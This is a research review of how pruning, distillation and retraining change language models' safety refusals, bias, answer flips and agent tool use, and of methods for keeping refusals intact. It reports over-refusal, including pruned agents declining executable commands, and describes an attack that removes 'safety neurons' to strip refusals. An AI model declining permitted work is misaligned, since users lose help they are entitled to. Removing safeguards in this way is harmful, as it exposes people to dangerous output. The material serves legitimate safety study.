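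With the jailbreak test excluded, the training-free models keep 95% to 101% of their safety score and the retrained ones keep 76% to 88%. Most of this gap comes from the Minitron models, whose history makes them unsuitable for the comparison, so it is not clear evidence that training-free pruning preserves safety better.

### Were the retrained models ever aligned?

The Minitron models were almost certainly base models, since NVIDIA's documentation describes both *Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Width-Base* and *Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth-Base* that way. NVIDIA distilled them on pretraining text with only a small portion of question-answering and alignment-style data. NVIDIA warns that both may give toxic responses, especially to toxic prompts.

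Von Rad and colleagues name the model family but not the checkpoints they used. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* identifies the public Depth model as the only available checkpoint of its kind, and confirms that it predates NVIDIA's alignment stages, which included instruction tuning and preference training. The low instruction-following scores, 45% to 49% of the dense model's, are also what one would expect from base models.

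The dense Llama in this comparison, by contrast, was a chat model. Comparing 36% with 87% therefore doesn't measure how many refusals pruning and distillation removed, because the Minitron models probably never had most of those refusals. The comparison lacks an unpruned base Llama as a control. If that model also refused about 36% of misuse requests, the Minitron recipe would have preserved its parent's refusal rate. The result is still a useful warning to anyone deploying one of these models as a chatbot.

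Low-Rank Clone is probably better evidence, since it followed instructions at 91% of the dense model's level, above both training-free versions of Qwen. On misuse requests, the most reliable of the three tests, it refused 81.2%, compared with 81.9% after SparseGPT and 85.9% after Wanda. It did five to ten points worse than those two versions on XSTest, but that test has only 200 prompts.

The two routes also produced models that differed in storage and speed. With half its weights set to zero, Llama still took up 15 GB and ran only 2% faster. Minitron-Depth took up 8.5 GB and processed text almost twice as fast as the dense model. A developer who needs that speed without retraining would have to use something like the 2:4 pattern, which came close to that speed on suitable hardware.

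The 2:4 versions of Llama kept only 61% to 68% of the dense model's knowledge score, far less than Minitron did. They refused 60% of misuse requests when pruned with Wanda and 68% when pruned with SparseGPT, compared with 87% for the dense model. Therefore, only models that bring little practical benefit on ordinary hardware kept nearly all of their safety at 50% sparsity.

### Pruning before or after instruction tuning

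Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*, ran a much more controlled comparison. They used the same base model (Llama-2-7B), pruning methods, sparsity and instruction data throughout, and changed only the order of pruning and instruction tuning. In one version they tuned the model and then pruned it, which is training-free pruning of a finished chat model. In the other they pruned the base model and then tuned it.

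They removed half the weights with four methods: magnitude pruning, SparseGPT, Wanda, and GBLM, which also uses gradients to score weights but doesn't train them. They placed the zeros either freely or in a 4:8 pattern, which keeps four of every eight consecutive weights. GPT-4 rated each model's chat responses on the MT-Bench test out of 10. A classifier judged the answers to TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In each cell, the first number is for the model pruned last and the second is for the model tuned last.

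| Pruning method | Chat quality | MMLU, % | TruthfulQA, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Magnitude | 2.68 / 5.09 | 31.1 / 38.6 | 30.5 / 37.5 |
| SparseGPT | 4.12 / 5.18 | 39.6 / 41.5 | 57.5 / 36.5 |
| Wanda | 3.86 / 5.25 | 36.7 / 39.6 | 41.9 / 35.9 |
| GBLM | 3.56 / 5.03 | 34.5 / 39.6 | 37.9 / 35.9 |
| Magnitude, 4:8 | 2.14 / 5.06 | 28.2 / 38.1 | 37.5 / 40.3 |
| SparseGPT, 4:8 | 3.09 / 5.04 | 33.1 / 40.2 | 36.7 / 42.0 |
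| Wanda, 4:8 | 2.40 / 5.18 | 30.2 / 38.2 | 48.8 / 35.5 |
| GBLM, 4:8 | 2.18 / 5.25 | 28.4 / 40.1 | 29.7 / 42.0 |

Tuning after pruning gave better chat quality and a higher MMLU score in every case. This is expected, because the remaining weights could adapt to the removal of the others.

The results for truthfulness are different. Pruning last gave the better TruthfulQA score in four of the eight pairs and tuning last in the other four, with averages of 40.1% for pruning last and 38.2% for tuning last. With SparseGPT and freely placed zeros, tuning last raised MMLU by two points but left TruthfulQA 21 points lower. That pair is a clear example of retraining that improves a benchmark while damaging behaviour outside it, but the same pattern did not appear with the other methods.

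The 21-point gap may also have come from something other than the order. The unpruned model in the table is the researchers' own reproduction of Tülu-2-7B, a public chat model trained on the same instruction data. Elsewhere in the same work, they report TruthfulQA scores of 32.3% for the original and 57.7% for their reproduction. If two dense models with nominally the same recipe can differ by 25 points, a single gap of 21 points is weak evidence that the order matters.

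Scores varied less among the models tuned last. They all scored between 35.5% and 42.0%, whichever method had pruned them and whether or not the zeros followed a pattern, while the models pruned last ranged from 29.7% to 57.5%. Tuning seems to have brought every pruned model to about the same level, much as training on one dataset's answers gave Thangarasa and colleagues' models nearly equal mathematics scores. A developer who tunes last may get a more predictable model, although here the models tuned last scored well below the dense reproduction.

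Results on toxicity and bias were mixed too. The models tuned last produced toxic text in at most 0.10% of responses on ToxiGen, a set of prompts meant to provoke hate speech, compared with at most 0.75% for the models pruned last. But the models tuned last were generally more likely to choose stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions.

Xu and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning explains this, since it also raised bias in unpruned models. On one measure, bias rose from 7.2 in the unpruned base model with 13 billion weights to 8.4 in the tuned version. If they are right, the models tuned after pruning picked up bias from the instruction data, whereas pruning after tuning weakened everything the tuning had taught, including the bias.

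None of these tests measures refusals. An experiment with the same design but using harmful requests would cost little by current standards and would answer more of the question than either of the larger comparisons.

### What differed besides the retraining

The studies leave different explanations open:

| Study | The same on both sides | Different besides the retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Dhoka and colleagues | Dense model, removed blocks, tests | Nothing in the models, but the retraining data resembled the tests |
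| Von Rad and colleagues | Model family, tests | Kind of pruning, final size, and alignment of the Minitron models |
| Xu, Gupta and colleagues | Base model, pruning method, sparsity, instruction data | Which weights the method removed, since it scored different models |

Which route looks better can depend on the amount of pruning alone. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) compared the routes on reasoning models at 50% and 60% sparsity. At 50%, training-free methods matched or beat Masked-LoRA, a form of LoRA retraining for sparse models. At 60%, retraining was clearly ahead. It raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on a coding test from 14.7% to 33.4%, while the best training-free method reached 19.5%. For a 14-billion-weight model, the retrained version scored 51.8% and the best training-free version 42.9%.

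One of the training-free methods steers the model while it writes, without changing any weights. Pruned reasoning models often keep going after they have found the right answer. At 60% sparsity, steering turned 36% of the 7-billion-weight model's endless responses into correct ones, while running the unsteered models again fixed about 17%. Steering made no difference to responses that had ended with a wrong answer. It can therefore undo some of the damage without retraining, provided the model can still find the right answer.

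This experiment didn't test safety, but if refusals follow the same pattern, retraining will do better than no retraining after heavy pruning and worse after light pruning. Dhoka and colleagues pruned heavily enough to destroy tool calling and mathematics, so their results provide little evidence about models that pruning has barely harmed.

Model size probably matters for the same reason. Von Rad and colleagues also pruned half the weights of several Qwen3 models with Wanda and tested them on grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 41% to 5% for the model with 0.6 billion weights, from 88% to 63% for the one with 8 billion, and from 89% to 79% for the one with 14 billion. Models as small as those Dhoka and colleagues used have less redundancy, so pruning alone may look worse in their study than it would on a large model.

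The effect of retraining is hard to separate from the effect of the data used. Dhoka and colleagues used a million tokens of the dense model's own answers, NVIDIA used 94 billion tokens of mostly general text, and Xu and colleagues used a public set of instructions. The Qwen results show that changing the data mixture alone can raise the share of unsafe prompts refused from about half to nearly all. The result of a comparison that includes only one retraining recipe may therefore not apply to others.

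Finally, retraining can only erase refusals that a model has already learned. Both NVIDIA and Xu and colleagues pruned base models, which had learned few. Dhoka and colleagues pruned and retrained finished chat models, but pruning had already removed many of the refusals that retraining could have damaged. A better test of whether retraining erases refusals would be to lightly prune a chat model, so that it still refuses almost every harmful request, and then retrain it on ordinary text with no safety examples.

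## Which other behaviours change while averages hold?

Gains and losses can cancel in a benchmark average, so a developer has to compare the pruned and dense models answer by answer to see what pruning changed. Most researchers who have made this comparison pruned without retraining, so there is much less evidence about retrained models.

### Counting flips

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, proposed two measures for this comparison. One is the flip rate, the share of answers that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If a compressed model loses $n_{\text{lost}}$ right answers out of $N$ and gains $n_{\text{gained}}$ new ones, then

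$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{n_{\text{lost}} + n_{\text{gained}}}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{change in accuracy} = \frac{n_{\text{gained}} - n_{\text{lost}}}{N}$$

Suppose a dense model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. If pruning makes 80 of those answers wrong and corrects 80 others, accuracy stays at 70% but the flip rate is 16%. Someone who relied on the original 700 correct answers would now find about one in nine of them wrong.

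This definition leaves out changes from one wrong option to another. When Dutta and colleagues also counted these changes on multiple-choice tests, flip rates rose by a further 20–40%.

Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within two points of the dense models', yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Pruning Llama-2-13B without retraining produced the same pattern. Flips on MMLU rose steadily as more weights were removed with Wanda, or as more of the last layers were removed, while accuracy changed little.

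Gains and losses nearly cancel even though a four-option question has three wrong answers and one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the probabilities of a model's first and second choices. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, the gap averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often. After one kind of 4-bit quantization, 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones changed.

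Suppose a model answers 500 four-option questions correctly and 500 incorrectly, and compression changes 10% of the correct answers and 20% of the incorrect ones. The model loses 50 correct answers, and 100 incorrect answers change. If half of those 100 become correct, overall accuracy stays the same. Choosing at random among the other three options would correct only a third of them, but a model's second choice tends to be better than random.

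Some answers would change even without compression, because chatbots usually pick their words partly at random. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) provide a rare check on this by running an unpruned 35-billion-weight Qwen model three times with random sampling. They also used REAP to remove between 10% and 90% of the model's experts, then retrained each version on about 50,000 smart-home commands. Average accuracy barely changed over most of this range, but 14.1% of the commands in HomeBench, a public test, succeeded with some versions and failed with others.

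| Kind of HomeBench command | Outcome differed among the unpruned model and nine pruned versions | Outcome differed among three runs of the unpruned model |
|---|---|---|
| Several actions or devices | 24.9% | 24.1% |
| Partly impossible to carry out | 33.7% | 18.4% |

For commands with several actions, pruning made outcomes only slightly less consistent than rerunning the same model did. For partly impossible commands, the difference was much larger. The comparison is rough, because ten models have more chances to disagree than three runs, and the ten models always chose the most likely next token. Retraining each version separately may also have caused some of the flips. A flip rate is hard to interpret without a baseline such as reruns of the same model.

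### Reading a KL divergence

Dutta and colleagues also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which distillation minimises, averaging it over every token of every answer option. It can detect shifts too small to change an answer. On MMLU, it ranked compressed models almost exactly as the flip rate did (rank correlation 0.98).

KL figures are harder to compare across different models or texts. Felicio found that, for one model on one text, the share of positions where the most likely token changes grows roughly as the square root of KL, so four times the KL means about twice as many changed tokens. This is because when compression shifts a model's raw scores by a small amount $\epsilon$, the gap between the top two tokens changes in proportion to $\epsilon$, but KL grows as $\epsilon^2$. The rule starts to fail above a KL of about 0.25, which pruned models can exceed.

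The number of flips also depends on how the divergence is spread over the text. Suppose two texts both have an average KL of 0.01. In one, every token has a KL of 0.01, so the average square root of the KL is 0.1. In the other, a quarter of the tokens have a KL of 0.04 and the rest have none, so the average square root is 0.05. The second text would have about half as many flips.

In grade-school mathematics, as in the second text, a few tokens account for most of the divergence. The number of flips for a given square root of KL varied fourfold across models and texts. Felicio compared pairs of compressed models, across different models and texts, whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. KL ranked 11% of these pairs wrongly, and total variation ranked 1% wrongly. Felicio did not retrain the pruned models.

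### Which examples change

Pruning affects some examples much more than others. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues showed that pruned and unpruned image models tend to disagree on certain pictures. These were more often mislabelled, of poor quality or crowded with several objects, and people also found them harder to classify. In 2020, Hooker and colleagues reported that compression also widened differences in how models treat underrepresented groups.

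Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues looked for the same pattern in text in *As easy as PIE* (2025). They used BERT and BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions. For each setting, they trained 30 copies and compared the majority answer of the pruned copies with that of the unpruned ones, which largely removes chance differences between training runs.

In one dataset, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When pruning alternated with retraining, BERT's majority answer changed on 5% of the test examples at 50% sparsity, 13% at 90% and 28% at 99%. Across the datasets, the examples whose answers changed were generally longer and contained more difficult words. They also included many of the examples that had mattered most in training, as measured by how far the model's early predictions were from the right label.

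Tropeano and colleagues stress that accuracy falls far more on these examples than on the whole dataset, but this is nearly true by definition because they selected the examples on which the majority answers differ. Their findings about the examples' characteristics are more informative, because a developer could use them to choose test cases.

All the pruned models in this experiment were trained after pruning, so retraining doesn't guarantee that damage will be evenly spread. But these were small classifiers trained for a single task, so the percentages probably don't apply to chatbots.

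### Bias by group and dialect

In their comparison of pruning before and after instruction tuning, Xu and colleagues also pruned Llama-2 and its instruction-tuned versions at sparsities from 10% to 60%, without retraining. They distinguished toxic text from stereotyped choices, such as deciding which of two people is more likely to hold a certain job. At high sparsity, toxicity scores often fell because the models no longer wrote proper English. Stereotyped choices stayed about as common or became more common with every method except magnitude pruning.

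As sparsity rose, levels of bias against different groups diverged, with no clear pattern in which groups fared worse. The unpruned models were also biased across dialects, and compression preserved that bias, so a developer who only looks for differences from the unpruned model would miss it.

In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) asked three chat models 12,148 questions from BBQ, a bias test. Each question leaves out the information needed to answer it. One might mention an older and a younger colleague, then ask which of them struggled with some new software. The three options are the older colleague, the younger colleague and "can't tell", which is the correct answer. A model guessing at random would pick the stereotype a third of the time.

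The table shows the results for Wanda, again without retraining.

| Model | Stereotyped answers: dense | At 50% sparsity | At 70% sparsity | Rise in perplexity at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% | 46.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% | 3.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% | 27.6% |

Perplexity was a poor guide to bias at 50% sparsity. Mistral was the most worrying case, because its perplexity hardly changed but it chose the stereotype far more often than chance. The other two models became no more biased, although their perplexity rose much more.

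Rath and Maliakkal also examined questions on which the dense model never gave the stereotyped answer in five runs. At 70% sparsity, pruned models gave that answer at least once on 48% to 59% of these questions. They describe this as new stereotypical behaviour, but much of it could be guessing. A model that guessed independently among three answers would pick the stereotype at least once in five runs on $1-(2/3)^5$, or 87%, of the questions.

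Gemma's answers at 70% sparsity look like guesses. It chose the stereotype 33% of the time, "can't tell" 34% of the time, and the remaining option 33% of the time. It seems to have lost the ability to recognise unanswerable questions rather than acquired a prejudice. That is still harmful if the model makes decisions about people.

Phi's average was stable at 50% sparsity, but some categories changed in opposite directions. Stereotyped answers about age fell from 30.1% to 22.4%, while those about race and ethnicity rose from 7.9% to 10.8%. The averages in the table give five question categories equal weight. If every question counted equally, Phi's average would rise slightly, from about 13.8% to 14.5%.

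In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) found larger shifts of this kind in models without retraining. They removed about 15% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ShortGPT and tested it on WinoBias, which measures stereotypes about gender and jobs. Stereotyped choices became about seven percentage points more common for men and nine points less common for women.

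They also report the groups with the most extreme shifts. After 2:4 pruning with SparseGPT, Llama's stereotyped choices about secretaries fell by 53 points (95% confidence interval: 14 to 78), while the overall rate fell by two. For questions about Down's syndrome, one pruned Qwen model shifted by 37.5 points towards the stereotype, but the confidence interval includes zero. Among many small groups, the largest shift will often be large by chance, so such results need a second test with more questions.

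### How quantization compares

Quantization can also change individual responses. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) tested 50 quantized versions of ten models on 13 bias datasets. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even where the average did not change significantly. Bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others.

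Responses the model had been uncertain about were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. Hua and colleagues then trained a model further to make it less certain before quantizing it, and more responses changed. This supports the explanation that compression mainly changes answers that had been only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

The 48–59% and the 21% measure different things, although Rath and Maliakkal compare them in suggesting that pruning is a categorically greater risk than quantization. Their 48–59% is the share of questions, among those the dense model had always answered without the stereotype, that got at least one stereotyped answer in five runs at very high sparsity. The 21% is the share of single responses that changed in either direction.

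Xu and colleagues compared quantization and pruning more fairly by running both on the same models and tests. Quantization that cut storage by 50% to 75% left performance, bias and toxicity mostly unchanged, while pruned models started to behave quite differently at about 40% sparsity.

### Common and rare facts

Wu and colleagues tested compressed models on PopQA, a set of factual questions sorted by how well known their subjects are. The models lost a larger share of their knowledge about well-known subjects than about obscure ones, though they still answered questions about the well-known subjects more accurately.

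Suppose accuracy falls from 50% to 30% on common facts and from 15% to 12% on rare ones. The model retains 60% of its accuracy on common facts and 80% on rare ones, although it is still more accurate on the common ones. With the 2:4 and 4:8 patterns, retention was 23 to 40 percentage points higher for rare facts than for the whole test, and 4 to 14 points lower for common facts.

One possible explanation is that models guessed some correct answers about obscure subjects from the wording of the question. A pruned model could still guess this way after forgetting the facts. Wu and colleagues did not test this, and the pattern was less consistent on Head-to-Tail, another set of questions sorted by popularity. It is too early to conclude that pruning generally spares rare knowledge.

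Even after light compression, models got wrong between 22% and 35% of the PopQA questions they had previously answered correctly. The range covers 4-bit quantization, Wanda at 30% sparsity, and ShortGPT with about 5% of the model removed. Average accuracy fell much less, so many wrong answers must also have become right.

Users may not be able to tell which answers have become wrong. Wu and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its own answer, adjusted to match how often such answers are right. After mild to moderate compression, median confidence in the newly wrong answers was about 0.4 to 0.6. Even a well-calibrated model is wrong half the time when its confidence is 0.5, but this range is high for PopQA, where the dense Llama got only 26% of the questions right.

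The usual measure of calibration error can also mislead. It often fell most in models that had collapsed, because their accuracy and confidence were both close to zero.

### Generated text against multiple choice

Pruning can leave multiple-choice scores nearly intact while ruining generated text, as it did with Llama-2-7B's summaries. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports scores, in percent, for Mistral-7B-Instruct after removing either the attention part or the feed-forward part of eight blocks, without retraining.

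| Test | Dense | Eight attention parts removed | Eight feed-forward parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five multiple-choice tests | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Average of five tests of generated text | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| Short Python programs | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Trivia answered in the model's own words | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

The eight attention parts contain about 4% of the model's weights. Removing them slightly raised the multiple-choice average but cut the average for generated text by about 40%.

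One reason is that a multiple-choice test ignores almost the whole vocabulary. Before a model turns its raw scores into probabilities, every possible token has a score. Suppose the test has two options and pruning changes the scores like this:

| Next token | Dense | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| "A", the right option | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| "B", the wrong option | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| A stray symbol | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The test compares only "A" with "B", so the pruned model still passes. But if it has to write its own answer, its most likely next token is the stray symbol.

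Something similar happens in real models. He et al. removed eight attention parts from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and gave it multiple-choice questions. The option letters were mostly not among its most likely tokens, but their ranking relative to each other often stayed the same. When the model had to write out the answer to a simple arithmetic problem, it produced meaningless characters.

He and colleagues trace the problem to the last step of the calculation, in which the model converts raw scores to probabilities. If pruning changes token $i$'s raw score by $\Delta z_i$, then at temperature $T$ the KL divergence is approximately

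$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2T^2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{i \sim p}(\Delta z_i)$$

where $p$ is the dense model's probabilities. Raising every score by the same amount has no effect, but raising some likely tokens and lowering others does. The internal activations and raw scores pointed in nearly the same direction before and after they pruned a single layer, while the probabilities changed much more. Methods that choose blocks by the similarity of their activations, as ShortGPT does, can therefore miss changes that matter for writing.

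The other reason is that errors accumulate. The dense and pruned models start from the same prompt, but each then also reads the text it has written, so an early difference affects everything that follows. If a pruned model had a 99% chance of writing the dense model's token at each step, their first 100 tokens would all match only 37% of the time. Many of the differences would be harmless rewording, but a wrong digit in a calculation usually makes the result wrong.

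He and colleagues leave the effect of retraining to future work. Pruning did not always ruin generated text in their tests, since Qwen still solved the arithmetic problem with four attention parts removed.

### Tools and agents

An agent carries out a task in several steps, often by calling software tools. It has to plan, choose a tool, format the call correctly and use the result. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested these skills in models quantized or pruned without retraining, including with Wanda and SparseGPT.

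How much compression hurt performance depended on the task. When models only had to write a plan, most compression methods reduced performance by less than 5%, with magnitude pruning the main exception. Pruning lowered tool-use performance more than quantization did, although models pruned with unstructured Wanda did about as well as the quantized models. Models lost more accuracy when they had to write a tool call in JSON than in plain text.

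Complete tasks, such as text games and simulated science experiments, were harder still. Most compressed models with about 7 billion weights did much worse on them, and only those compressed with Wanda or one quantization method still performed acceptably. Unlike a plan, which is a single piece of text, a complete task needs many correct steps in a row, so small losses at each step could add up. A developer who tests only planning could overestimate how well a pruned model will work as an agent.

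Dong and colleagues also tested unpruned models that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1. The results suggest that training on another model's answers can weaken other abilities. On a set of planning games, the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B made 33% progress and the distilled Qwen model of the same size made 1%. However, DeepSeek started from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, so the distillation may not account for the whole difference.

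Zhang and colleagues provide the main evidence on agents retrained after pruning. They pruned three dense Qwen models and the mixture-of-experts model, retrained all four on the same smart-home commands, and scored each part of a command separately. In "dim the bedroom light to 50", for example, the operation is "set", the device is the bedroom light, the argument is brightness, and the value is 50.

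Removing half of a dense model reduced accuracy by an average of 24.2 percentage points for the device, 21.1 for the operation, 20.7 for the value and 14.5 for the argument. The retrained models were more likely to give the right kind of command than to identify the lamp or number the user meant, so a correctly formatted command can still switch off the wrong device.

Heavily pruned models also declined more commands that could have been carried out. The unpruned Qwen3-4B declined 7.7% of these executable commands. With half the model removed, the share rose to 56.2% when the pruning deleted a run of consecutive blocks and to 80.8% when it used FLAP. The FLAP version still correctly took no action on 99.9% of impossible commands, so a test containing only those would have given it a near-perfect score.

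Zhang and colleagues suggest that declining a command is easier than working out the right device and value, so a weakened model declines instead. Retraining may have encouraged this, because part of the training data came from HomeBench, and about 40% of HomeBench's test commands are impossible. If the training commands are similar, a model that can no longer identify devices could often reduce its training loss by declining.

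The pruned models were not tested before retraining, so it is unclear how much of the over-refusal came from pruning and how much from retraining. Testing the same pruned models before retraining, and again after retraining with fewer impossible commands, would help separate the two effects.

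## How can safety behaviour be kept and checked after pruning?

Developers can protect refusals during pruning, restore some of the removed weights afterwards, prepare the dense model beforehand, or repeat alignment training at the end. Each method has helped in some experiments, but none is reliable enough to replace a safety test of the finished model.

### Protecting refusals during pruning

The cheapest precaution is to put harmful requests and refusals into the calibration set, which helped Chhabra and Khalili's models resist adversarial suffixes. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* goes further and chooses which parts of the model to skip while the model is running:

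1. Before deployment, run web text, harmless prompts and harmful prompts through the model, and record how active each input channel of certain matrices is on each kind of text.
2. When new prompts arrive, run a small part of them a few layers ahead to estimate which channels they will use.
3. Compare this estimate with the harmless and harmful records, using KL divergence.
4. If the prompts look more like the harmful ones, keep the channels that are most active on harmful prompts, and fill the remaining places by ordinary importance. Otherwise, use ordinary importance alone.
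5. Run the prompts through the channels that remain.

For example, pruning 30% of 1,000 channels leaves 700. If the prompts look harmful, those 700 include the 300 channels most active on harmful text.

At 30% pruning, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 57% of the test prompts with this method and 38% with the same dynamic pruning but no safety step. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper's text and table disagree on the share of wrongly accepted prompts. The text gives 21.6% for the method and 35.3% for the baseline, while the table gives 25.4% and 31.3%. The method does better in both, by about 14 points in the text and 6 in the table. The published inequality for step 4 also has the opposite sign from the description, so anyone who reimplements the method should check it.

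The method saves computation but not memory, because different prompts need different channels and the whole model has to stay loaded. It also fails whenever step 3 misclassifies a harmful prompt as harmless.

A developer who wants a permanently smaller model could score each weight's importance for safety and remove the least important ones. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) found that removing the neurons with the lowest safety scores slightly improved resistance to attacks and left accuracy largely stable. Removing weights at random made the model less safe, and removing only 10% of them this way ruined its accuracy.

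### Restoring a few weights afterwards

If a pruned model has already lost refusals, a developer who still has the dense model can put some of its weights back. Li and colleagues did this for the six vision-language models they had pruned:

1. Switch off each attention head of the dense model in turn, and pick the heads that most affect how the model represents harmful prompts.
2. Score the weights in those heads twice with the pruning method's own formula, once on harmful prompts with refusals and once on harmless prompts with ordinary answers.
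3. Restore the removed weights that score high for refusals and only narrowly missed the cut for ordinary answers.

In symbols, the restored set is

$$\big(S^{\text{safety}}_{q} \cap S^{\text{ordinary}}_{p_{\max}}\big) \setminus S^{\text{ordinary}}_{p}$$

where $S_q$ is the top $q$ percent of weights by the score named above it. At 50% sparsity, $p$ is 50. If $p_{\max}$ were 60, only weights ranked between the top 50% and the top 60% for ordinary answers could return. This limit is meant to prevent the restored weights from harming ordinary performance.

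The table shows results at 50% sparsity with Wanda. The third column gives the share of lost safety that was recovered after pruning.

| Model | Unsafe responses: pruned → restored | Loss recovered | Weights restored, per million removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 14.5% → 11.0% | 27% | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 22.2% → 16.8% | 35% | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 9.0% → 7.9% | 17% | 7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 17.6% → 14.6% | 104% | 39 |
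| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 17.7% → 17.0% | 15% | 80 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 18.1% → 17.1% | 37% | 180 |

These are large effects for so few weights, but most of the damage usually remained. The restored Qwen2.5-VL still gave about six times as many unsafe responses as the dense model. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral recovered fully, but it had lost only three points.

Restoration adds almost nothing to the model's size and needs no training. Ordinary scores changed little in most models, although Llama-3.2-Vision's fell by about two points. The safety measure counts only unsafe responses, so it doesn't measure whether the restored models also refuse harmless requests more often.

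The method also reduced unsafe responses in models with 2:4 sparsity, but putting a third weight back into a group of four breaks the pattern that lets the chip skip zeros. A developer would have to store the restored weights separately or remove others from the same groups.

A developer has to test each combination of restored weights, because restoring more isn't always better. Zong and colleagues found that adding safety-trained blocks to a model could lower its refusal rate.

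### Preparing the dense model

Pruning is especially dangerous if refusals depend on a few neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, train a model to refuse without those neurons, then give them back:

1. Run pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts through the model. In each layer, find the 1% of neurons whose activity differs most between the two, switch them off, and repeat until there have been five rounds.
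2. Turn them all back on, then switch off only the highest-ranked ones and train the rest of the model on pairs of better and worse responses.
3. At regular intervals during training, switch off more of the neurons found in step 1, until all of them are off.
4. After training, switch them all back on.

The finished model has its original safety neurons as well as whatever it learned to use in their absence.

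Dashtbani and Dmitrienko then attacked four models by again finding and removing safety neurons. The scores below range from 0 (no useful harmful information) to 1 and are based on the most harmful response to each of 313 harmful prompts across all rounds of the attack.

| Model | Original, 5 rounds | Trained, 5 rounds | Trained, 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
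| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Some of the improvement comes from more safety training alone. Gemma's score fell from 0.71 to 0.52 after the same training with no neurons switched off, about 40% of the full gain. Switching off random neurons gave 0.50, and switching off all the safety neurons at the start gave 0.38, so the choice of neurons and the gradual schedule both seem to matter.

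The training used only 2,000 examples, but it needed a second copy of the model in memory for comparison. MMLU scores fell by up to 3.2 points and science test scores by up to 3.7, while TruthfulQA scores rose by 9 to 14. Over-refusal rose from 2% to 4% in Gemma and stayed level or fell in the other models. The over-refusal results may be too optimistic, because the 100 test prompts came from the same collection as 150 of the training examples.

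Nobody has shown that this training protects a model against ordinary compression. The attack removes neurons because they matter for safety, whereas Wanda removes weights because they matter little on its calibration text. Spreading refusals across more of the model could help, since no single loss would then disable them. It could also make refusals more fragile if many weak contributions are easier to prune away than a few strong ones. Pruning the original and trained versions of a model with Wanda and comparing their refusals would show whether the training helps that model.

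Many mixture-of-experts models have shared experts, which process every token regardless of which other experts the router chooses. *SEAL* (2026) strengthens safety behaviour in these shared experts so that they can partly compensate when someone prunes the others. The benefit was more limited in Qwen3.5, probably because most of that model's safety behaviour depends on the experts that the router chooses. A developer should therefore find out which experts a model's safety behaviour depends on before relying on this method.

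### Repeating alignment training

Alignment training after pruning lets the remaining weights adapt to the loss of the others, and it may not need much data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) studied two families of unpruned models that had become less safe after fine-tuning on harmless data. Ten safety examples were enough to reduce the success rate of harmful requests to 0% in models fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough in models fine-tuned on 5,000. Starting the response with an apology also restored many refusals without changing any weights, so the fine-tuning had probably not erased what the models had learned about harmful requests.

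A pruned model could be harder to repair because it has lost weights as well as learned behaviour. Dhoka and colleagues restored nearly all of one pruned model's refusals by retraining it with safety data, which gives some reason for optimism, but the retraining also restored the model's over-refusal. A 0% success rate for harmful requests is therefore not enough to show that a repair has worked.

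Large developers already retrain their pruned models, though not always for safety. According to NVIDIA's *Model Information* page for Llama 3.2, Meta made its models with 1 and 3 billion weights by pruning, used distillation to recover performance, then ran several rounds of alignment training. Each round included training on example answers, selecting among the model's own answers, and training on preferences.

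NVIDIA's engineers saw side effects when they repeated alignment training for *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2*. Reinforcement learning improved instruction following but lowered scores on a knowledge test, and a short extra distillation restored them. A further round of reinforcement learning made the model better at chat and worse on other benchmarks, so NVIDIA averaged the weights from before and after that round. The engineers could correct these losses because they were measuring those skills, and correcting any loss of refusals would require measuring refusals too.

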